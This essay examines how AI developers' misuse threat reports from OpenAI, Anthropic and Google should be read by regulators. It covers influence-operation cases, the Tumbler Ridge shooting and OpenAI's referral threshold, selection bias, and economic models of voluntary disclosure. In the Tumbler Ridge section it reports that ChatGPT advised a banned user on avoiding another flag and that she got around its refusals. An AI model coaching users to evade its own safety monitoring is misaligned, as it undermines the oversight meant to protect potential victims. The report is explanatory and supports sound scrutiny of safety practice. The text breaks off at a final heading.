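# Reading AI developers' threat reports as signals to regulators

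## What AI developers' threat reports are

A threat report describes misuse of an AI developer's own models and what the developer did in response. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published such reports since early 2024, and Anthropic and Google, the makers of Claude and Gemini, publish their own series. The reports are also called misuse reports or threat-intelligence reports, after the computer-security term for information about attackers that defenders collect and share. No law requires the companies to release them. The reporting laws in California and New York cover a narrower class of serious incidents.

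Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person or group, such as a swindler having a chatbot write the messages for a fake dating profile. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software) takes significant uninstructed actions that breach limits set by its operator. For example, an agent that a company set to clear out old files might break into a system the company had put off limits. Threat reports deal with misuse, so a reader who finds no control incidents in them can't infer anything about how often control incidents happen.

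### How the reports have changed

OpenAI's early reports each covered several cases. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described campaigns that try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. That October, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) presented ten cases, including a job scam apparently run from Cambodia and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. The drop from more than 20 to ten is not evidence that misuse declined, because the first figure counts operations that OpenAI disrupted and the second counts cases that it chose to write up.

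OpenAI's February 2026 report still covered scams and influence operations together, but its later reports were narrower. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covered two groups of accounts that both seemed to come from China and posted about American technology policy. In August, OpenAI published a report on a single Russian campaign. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian operation that had worked behind a sham think tank and invented journalists. OpenAI has also republished cases from its larger reports as separate pages, such as *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), about posts on the South China Sea and Hong Kong. Readers now get more detail about each operation but less about what else was happening at the time. OpenAI also tends to choose a separate publication date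 for each case.

Anthropic has published less often. It issued reports in March, August and November 2025, the last on a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September 2026 and covers misuse ranging from fraud to biological misuse. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes its reports under the series title "GTIG AI Threat Tracker". Microsoft's security researchers write something closer to traditional threat intelligence. As Anthropic noted, they published a report in July 2026 on a technique for stealing data and planting malware, which a Russian espionage operator also used against hotel guests. Anthropic had caught the operator using Claude, so it could describe what the operator had asked the model to do, whereas Microsoft's report was about the technique.

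The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed thirty AI companies in the United States and China for *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025). It checked whether each company publishes detailed, publicly available information on novel risks involving its products, services or consumers. Sixty percent of the American firms did, but none of the Chinese firms did.

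A firm could pass that test without publishing a threat report in the sense used here, because "novel risks" is a wider category than misuse of a company's own models. The share of firms that passed also doesn't measure how many cases each firm published or how good those reports were. More importantly, the test covered only public documents, while Chinese rules require reports to the state, so a Chinese developer could report every case it found to its government and still fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several of these rules. Under the measures on generative AI that China adopted in 2023, for example, a provider that detects illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities.

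The review also came from AI Imperative 2030, a programme whose stated purpose is to argue that an American-led "open world" must win the AI race. The finding that American companies are the open ones suits that purpose. It may well be right about what the public can read, but it is poor evidence about what Chinese officials know.

### One case, start to finish

OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, is short and has four parts, headed Actor, AI activity, Non-AI activity and Impact.

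Under "Actor", OpenAI described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia", without saying how many there were. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to hide any sign that a Russian had written the English. They connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community that claimed a street address in Israel. OpenAI did not name the operators or whoever employed them.

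The section on AI activity covers what the operators did with ChatGPT. They mostly generated social media posts that linked to the institute's articles and replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter platform. One operator also produced German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which attacked Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in five countries.

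The longest part covers what the operators did without OpenAI's models. The institute's website listed famous scholars as its experts and had a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles from the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One of these, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian food scientist. Another article called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called it the traffic-light coalition, after its three parties' colours, and *svetofor* is a Slavic word for traffic light, so the text was very probably a machine translation. The investigators also found real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but wrote that they could not determine what role those people played.

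The report next covers the campaign's impact. Typical posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale published by the Brookings Institution for judging how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI responded by banning the accounts and publishing the report, which has no separate heading for the response.

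Outsiders can compare the institute's articles with the originals, but no one outside OpenAI can read the prompts, count the accounts or confirm where the users were. The best-documented part of the report therefore concerns work in which ChatGPT had no role, and readers have to trust OpenAI on the part about ChatGPT.

The evidence can be shakier than that. In the Russian half of the October 2026 report, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write memos to their superiors about their own successes. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says they claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. This claim had some outside support, since a Peruvian outlet had covered such an event and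 a Polish member of the European Parliament had reacted to news of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 because of that reaction, the first it had disrupted at that level. But OpenAI also found the operators taking credit for events they had not caused. A threat report may have to start from memos like these, whose writers have reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

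Anthropic's investigators also try to measure uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. They break this down into speed, scale and depth. Uplift is always an estimate, and informed people can disagree about it, because nobody can watch the same gang run the same operation without a chatbot. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quoted OpenAI's judgement that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR much the same about the Russians but thought the Iranians had gained more. They had used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and had placed almost 100 of the articles. In his view, a similar operation a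 few years earlier would have struggled to write prose that real outlets would accept.

Reports on hacking often include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that let others look for the same attack, such as a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Anthropic's September 2026 report, for example, gives a domain name that imitated the French national police. A security team can use this without taking much on trust, because it can search for the domain in its own records.

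### Who reads them

The companies mention defenders more than any other readers. Defenders include security teams, social media platforms and rival AI developers. Rivals have a particular need for the reports because some attackers use several companies' models, and each developer sees only its own part of such an operation and has to learn the rest from others. In October 2025, in a report also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly finding such attackers. One Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts for video that it apparently meant to generate elsewhere.

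Anthropic stated that none of its September 2026 cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one of illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Customers and investors, such as a hospital deciding whether to buy the service or a fund deciding whether to invest in the company, will probably care more about that statement than about the names of the malware.

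Journalists bring the reports to a wider audience, and some corroborate them with new evidence. Antoniuk pointed out that OpenAI did not identify any of the outlets that had run the Iranian articles. NPR named two, the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos. It also cited an NBC News count of at least 21 articles by four fake authors in the Monitor, which has since removed the author pages. Much coverage adds less evidence. The National (2026), writing about Anthropic's September report, quoted an X user who complained that the company makes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without asking questions.

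Lawmakers and regulators are the most important readers of these reports because they are deciding what developers must do, and the companies write with them in mind. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI listed governments among those it hoped to help. The report described Chinese accounts posting that data centres were pushing up Americans' electricity bills, a current political issue. OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully, but it called the matter significant because it saw foreign operators testing messages against the infrastructure on which American AI depends. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had a stake in how officials understood the opposition to them. The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America’s tech debates* covered OpenAI's findings alongside remarks by the congressman John Moolenaar, who accused the Chinese Communist Party of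 working to divide Americans over data centre construction.

Officials rely on these reports because they have little evidence of their own. They can see some results of misuse, such as a fraud complaint or a hacked ministry, but the developer holds the prompts and account records that would connect the harm to a model. When the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood gave Congress written testimony in April 2026 about Chinese firms distilling American models, he cited the American companies' own accusations as support, including Google's Threat Tracker. Developers don't make up for this lack of evidence by being open in other ways. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that they averaged 40 points out of 100, down from the year before, in the 2025 edition of an index of their general openness, which covers matters such as training data and environmental impact.

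### Reading a report as a signal

A regulator can read a threat report for its contents, such as what a Russian group did and that OpenAI banned it. It can also read the report as a signal, using the company's decision to publish to infer things it cannot see, such as how well the company polices its service. To do this, the regulator has to compare how likely a careful company and a careless one would be to publish that case, in those words, on that date.

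A report is stronger evidence that a developer is careful when careless developers are less likely to publish one. As a made-up example, suppose a regulator initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. It believes a careful developer would have a 90% chance of publishing something like the August 2026 report, and a careless one an 80% chance, since even a lax company catches a few propagandists and likes getting credit for it. On seeing the report, the regulator should raise its estimate that the developer is careful only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If a careless developer had only a 10% chance of producing such a report, the estimate should rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

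The report is the same in both calculations, and all of it may be true. The regulator's conclusion depends on how often a careless company would have had such a case and chosen to publish it, a figure the report does not include.

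## How a case of misuse gets into a report, or stays out

Whether a developer publishes a case depends on a series of decisions its staff make, mostly in private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the company's methods, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. A case can drop out at several of them. Investigators work out who was behind the misuse only "where the evidence allows", and the company shares what it learned only "when relevant".

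### Flags, reviews and bans

Software probably flags most cases first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as threatening or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching against known files. Anthropic also has software summarise users' exchanges with Claude, so that reviewers can find the worrying ones without reading everything. Some leads come from intelligence partners and public sources.

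Detection software mostly finds what people set it to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material at a time when some users were losing touch with reality. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress and did not see how common such conversations were. Staff also choose how sensitive the software is. If it is too sensitive, reviewers get more harmless conversations than they can handle, and if it is not sensitive enough, real cases never reach a person. Even people inside a company find it hard to estimate how much misuse goes unflagged.

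Human reviewers then read the flagged conversation in context. At OpenAI they can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate it for closer review. A crime novelist's conversation can be flagged for the same reasons as a criminal's, so many flags should be dismissed. Others may go no further because nobody has time for them. OpenAI has described the reviewers who handle threats to other people as "a small team", and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

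Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The increase isn't evidence that misuse grew eightfold, because the totals include people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company doesn't break them down by offence. Banned users can appeal, but to Anthropic itself. In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

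A ban also costs the company its view of the user, who may open a new account or move to another developer's model.

### Investigation and attribution

Few banned accounts get a full investigation. Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how much investigators can learn from one. Anthropic traced an espionage operation to Chinese speakers who were probably living in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group had targeted roughly fifty organisations and used AI agents to search for flaws in security products while the operators were away.

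Other attributions are more tentative. Anthropic said its identification of a Russian espionage operator was "consistent with" public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It described a set of data thieves as suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective. Readers can't tell how many other cases Anthropic left out because it could not attribute them even this tentatively.

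Some attackers make misuse harder to investigate by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, and his tools mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners. In such an attack, the company's records initially point to an innocent customer. Anthropic worked out what had happened in this case, but a less persistent investigator might have closed the customer's account and looked no further.

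### The Tumbler Ridge account

A company that bans a user also has to decide whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI tells only the user about most of its bans, including those for violence. This practice became a political issue because of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young woman from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities" (AP, *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, 2026), and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Mother Jones (2026) reported that company leaders decided the case did not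 meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported about 25 injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. The public learned of the ban and the internal debate ten days after the killings, when the Journal reported both and OpenAI confirmed them.

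Canadian ministers met the company the following Tuesday. Two days later Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) repeated that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today.

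She said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on these criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened its threshold before the attack. But she did not mention any review of the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old threshold. A company that changes its threshold without reviewing its earlier decisions leaves in place those it would now consider mistakes.

The letter also disclosed that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised to improve that system, periodically review the thresholds of the automated detectors, and set up a direct contact for Canadian police.

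Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. But the police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. A referral would have let the police consider the conversations alongside that history, which reviewers reading a ChatGPT account would have been unlikely to know.

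In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026). Who made that decision is now in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed on 2 September by people present at the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

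The plaintiffs made part of their allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim first-hand knowledge, and Kwon was defending his own department. In both versions, no one outside OpenAI had a say in the decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit on AI risks, told Bond that this is the problem with letting AI companies regulate themselves. He wants the law to require them to report violent threats.

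Later in September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Two days later, Mother Jones published the first public description of what was in the two ChatGPT accounts. Its reporter, Mark Follman, reported that the shooter had told ChatGPT about the ban, and that the chatbot had explained the ban and advised her on avoiding another flag. ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but she got around the refusals. The Canadian Press (2026) pointed out in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* that the article does not describe its sources. Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about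 OpenAI*.

Follman also asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and the company declined to answer his questions. OpenAI has said it was not aware of the account before the attack, but its software may have flagged the account without any employee reading the flag. Days after the article appeared, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, noted that he might have meant a digital safety bill his government had already proposed.

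On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no count of arrests or charges. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference its looser referral criteria made or how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its statement that referrals were disrupting violent plots.

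One case involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. Police held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not what ChatGPT replied. If that is right, OpenAI chose to leave out the replies, and it had an interest in how they looked.

OpenAI also leaves some of its successes unannounced, or at least is slow to announce them. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, the police arrested him and he later pleaded guilty. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) wrote in August, in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, that OpenAI's role had only just come to light. So a regulator should not assume that every unpublished case is embarrassing, since privacy and a pending trial are also ordinary reasons for a company to say nothing.

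OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact counts of reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026) and of government requests for user data, but not of misuse bans or referrals over violence. The company has promised a Community Safety Report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to particular figures.

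### Choosing, editing and timing

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven harm areas, none of which fits a lone user describing a shooting: hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations, distillation, biological misuse and work on conventional weapons. OpenAI's threat report of 25 February 2026, published the day before O'Leary's letter, also dealt largely with organised groups, judging by Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The article mentions accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI had probably prepared the report well before the Tumbler Ridge story broke, so the date is weak evidence that the company was trying to change the subject.

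Anthropic says openly that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. This is a sensible way to choose cases for a report meant to warn defenders, who gain little from reading about another crude phishing email. But it also means the cases can't show what most misuse looks like. Anthropic did not explain in its introduction who judged what was notable or how many cases it passed over.

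Anthropic's editing also removed almost all the victims' names, so a reader learns that data thieves reached tens of millions of passenger records at "an airline" and stole more than a terabyte from "a technology provider". This protects the victims, but it also stops outsiders from comparing Anthropic's account with theirs. Anthropic was also vague about what happened afterwards, writing that it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In the ShinyHunters case it added that it had contacted victims, but for the Changsha group it mentioned only bans and extra monitoring, so readers can't tell whether anyone warned the organisations that group targeted.

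Anthropic was more definite about its own security. A Russian-speaking criminal had tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and the company stated that every attempt had failed and that he never compromised its systems. This may well be true, and customers have good reason to want to know it, but Anthropic also had every reason to say it, and readers can't check it.

Anthropic collected eight months of work into one publication, so it may have published a case it disrupted in December nine months later. Delay can protect an investigation or give a software maker time to fix a flaw, and Anthropic may have warned the people affected long before publication. But lawmakers drafting rules in the spring of 2026 couldn't take these cases into account unless the company had briefed them privately.

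### A wider sample

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. This gave them 13,873 observations, so they could report proportions, which a set of case studies does not provide.

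Most of the 832 account holders were preparing attacks. Of the total, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement (moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network). In the September report, by contrast, AI directly carried out or coordinated a majority of the cyber operations. Part of the gap may reflect a real change in misuse, since the September cases are later on average, but publishing the most novel cases would produce a similar gap even if misuse had not changed.

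The 832 accounts are not a random sample either. Anthropic had to detect, investigate and ban each one, and the researchers then kept only those with enough detail to match to the catalogue. Users who did little or hid it well are less likely to have left enough detail. For comparison, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025, with 690,000 in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second.

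Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score that adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. They interpreted the rise as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledged that better detection may have contributed.

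Better detection could produce the whole rise. Suppose that in the first half Anthropic caught 200 low-risk users and 100 riskier ones, so that 33% were riskier. If its tools got better at spotting riskier users, it might catch 200 low-risk users and 250 riskier ones in the second half. The riskier share would rise to 56% even if attackers hadn't changed what they were doing. Guru and colleagues also pointed to more requests for help with work inside a victim's network, which better detection could explain too, because those requests come from the same accounts.

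### From flags to published cases

Neither company publishes enough figures to follow its cases from the first flag to the finished report. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how quickly a large number of cases can shrink between those two points.

| Step | What is left | Who decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags accounts | 40,000 accounts | Staff who set the thresholds | Misuse the software misses |
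| Reviewers ban violators | 8,000 accounts | Reviewers | False alarms and misjudged cases |
| Investigators look closer | 400 accounts | Investigators and their managers | Minor or routine misuse |
| Investigators link accounts | 80 operations | Investigators | Separate accounts become single cases |
| Evidence supports a clear story | 40 operations | Investigators | Cases nobody can explain or attribute |
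| Company publishes | 10 operations | Not disclosed | Ordinary, sensitive or awkward cases |

The company publishes one case for every 4,000 flags. At five accounts per operation, its report covers 50 of the 8,000 accounts it banned.

Now suppose misuse doubles and every other rate stays the same. The company has 80 well-documented operations to choose from instead of 40, but if its report has room for only ten, it still publishes ten. A lawmaker who compared the number of cases in the two reports would see no change.

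Selection can also distort the mix of cases. Suppose AI did most of the work in eight of the 40 documented operations, or 20%. A company that wanted the most novel cases might publish all eight and only two others. AI would then have done most of the work in 80% of the published cases, even if the company described every case accurately.

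## When silence reveals bad news, and when it does not

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions a company gains nothing by choosing which cases to publish, because readers assume the worst about whatever it leaves out. Every company with something better than the worst to report then has a reason to report it. Economists call this unravelling. If unravelling worked for AI developers, a regulator could treat a missing report as bad news and would have little need for a law requiring reports.

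### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are in it. He may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

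The same reasoning applies to a developer's record. Suppose each developer has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it controls misuse, and all scores are equally likely. A developer can prove its score or keep quiet, and it wants the regulator to rate it as highly as possible. If every developer kept quiet, the regulator would rate them all at the average, 0.5, so those with scores above 0.5 would do better to prove them. Only developers between 0 and 0.5 would then stay silent, and the regulator's rating for silence would fall to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now have a reason to speak, the rating would fall to 0.125, and so on until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by speaking.

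*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a "persuasion game," in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of its examples was a regulated firm and its regulator. In Milgrom's proof, no company will accept a rating below its true score, since it could prove the score instead. A regulator who reasons correctly is right on average, so if no rating is too low, none can be too high either, and every rating must match the true score.

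The result doesn't depend on competition or on a company's wish to keep its customers. Grossman modeled a monopolist who would never see the buyer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. In his model, a law against lying is enough, and a law requiring disclosure adds nothing.

But the argument depends on four conditions. The regulator must be able to check what a company tells it, disclosure must put no burden on the company, the regulator must know that the company has the information, and the regulator must be sceptical enough to read silence as the worst possible news.

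Threat reports are only partly checkable, since outsiders can't read the prompts. Statements that take no resources to make and that nobody can check are called cheap talk, which needs a different model. Milgrom also pointed out that the decision-maker must be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as the individual facts. Readers of threat reports can't check that statement.

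He also worked out that when the decision-maker has time for only some of the facts, the interested party shows the most favourable ones, and the decision-maker assumes that anything left out is no better than the worst fact shown. Readers of threat reports are in a similar position, since few would read 400 case studies. Suppose a company handled 40 cases, and its scores for handling them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it publishes only its best ten, those average about 0.87, although all 40 average 0.5. A reader who knows that there were 40 cases can correct for the selection. Without that total, the reader can't tell whether ten well-handled cases came from a good company that had 12 or a mediocre one that had 400.

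### When the company may not know

A regulator often can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. His explanation was that investors aren't sure the managers have any such information.

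To see how this stops the unravelling, suppose a company learns its score with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. It can prove a score it has learned, but it can't prove that it has learned nothing. Companies that know their scores disclose those above some threshold *t* and hide those below it.

Silent companies are then a mixture. The ignorant ones make up 1 − *p* of all companies and have an average score of ½. The ones hiding a low score make up *pt* of all companies and have an average score of *t*/2. The regulator's rating for a silent company is the average over both groups:

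[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A company whose score is exactly *t* must do equally well by disclosing or keeping quiet, so this rating must equal *t*. Multiplying out and rearranging gives:

*pt*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

| Chance that a company knows its score (*p*) | Threshold below which it hides the score (*t*) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
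|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

When half of companies know their scores (*p* = 50%), a company with a score of 0.05 can stay silent and get a rating of 0.41, because the regulator can't distinguish it from companies that don't know their scores. Even when 99% of companies know their scores, those with scores below 0.09 still hide them.

In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) showed that the threshold falls as investors become more confident that managers are holding bad news. In their model, if investors learn some bad news on their own, managers may come forward to show that things are not as bad as people fear, which reveals that they had the information all along. OpenAI likewise confirmed its ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter only after a newspaper had reported it.

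Some AI developers are much more likely than others to know about misuse of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have published so many investigations that they clearly have people looking for misuse, so a long gap in either company's reports would be suspicious. A start-up without an investigations team could publish nothing for years without seeming to hide anything. A developer that releases its model's weights (the numbers that let others run the model on their own computers) can't see most of what people do with it. Even a company with many investigators may not know about a kind of misuse it hasn't told them to look for.

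Regulators know least about models that developers use only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Regulators can infer almost nothing from a developer's silence about a model they don't know exists.

In Dye's model, a company can expect a higher rating if it looks for misuse, even though nobody can accuse it of hiding misuse that it never looked for. Suppose the regulator thinks that half of all companies know their scores. A company that doesn't know its score gets a rating of 0.41. A company that looks can stay silent and still get 0.41 if its score is lower than that, and it can prove its score if it is higher. Before looking, it can therefore expect an average rating of about 0.59.

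A company's reason to remain ignorant must therefore come from outside the model. Monitoring costs money, and what a company learns can be used against it in court. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI's staff had read and discussed, and a company that had never reviewed the conversations would have faced a different case. A legal duty to monitor would give companies less reason to avoid looking.

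Regulators could also get more disclosure by finding out which companies have investigated possible misuse. In Dye's model in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, investors have some chance of learning whether a firm has received information. As that chance rises, the disclosure threshold falls, so firms disclose more bad news. An official who knew that a developer had investigated a suspected fraud ring could ask what it found, even without knowing anything else about the case.

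### When disclosure is costly

A company may withhold information that the regulator knows it has, because disclosure is expensive. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed this problem in 1983. Suppose that disclosing reduces a company's payoff by *c*, measured on the same 0-to-1 scale as its score. If every company below *t* keeps quiet, the regulator rates them all at their average score, *t*/2. A company at the threshold gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by keeping quiet. These are equal at the threshold, so *t* = 2*c*.

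When disclosure has a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of companies stay silent, and at 0.3, the worst 60% do. At 0.5 or more, disclosure isn't worthwhile even for the best. A regulator who knows the cost can still work out the average score of the silent companies, but can't tell them apart. At a cost of 0.3, for example, a silent company could have a score of 0.02 or 0.58.

The costs of publishing a misuse case include investigators' time, legal review and the risk of showing attackers how the company caught them. Unlike Verrecchia's *c*, these costs vary from case to case. Publishing a case that could bring a lawsuit costs much more than publishing one about comment spam. If the costliest cases also reflect worst on the company, silence about them is worse news than the simple formula implies.

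A developer may also stay silent because a warning could spur its rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. The announcement alerted defenders, but competitors also learned from it how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from this episode and models a laboratory deciding whether to publish verified evidence of a danger when a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. In Ding's model, a laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when a rival speeds up, so advanced laboratories withhold such evidence more often.

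A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose publishing a warning is worth 4 units to any laboratory, and the expense of preparing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Suppose also that a rival speeds up after every warning, which sets an ordinary laboratory back 1 unit and an advanced one 3. The ordinary laboratory then publishes when its expense is below 3, or 30% of the time, and the advanced one when its expense is below 1, or 10% of the time. If half of the laboratories holding such evidence are advanced, only a quarter of the published warnings come from them. A regulator who relied on warnings to find the most advanced dangerous work would mostly look at ordinary laboratories.

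Paying laboratories to publish warnings could lead them to publish more. But Ding found that, over part of the model's range, a larger reward also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each warning, which a regulator who counted only the warnings would miss.

The model is about evidence that an AI system is dangerous, and most misuse cases give rivals much less information than such evidence would. A competitor learns little from a report that someone used a chatbot to write messages for a romance scam, but may learn more from a report that AI agents found flaws in security products while their operators were away.

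### When readers are too trusting

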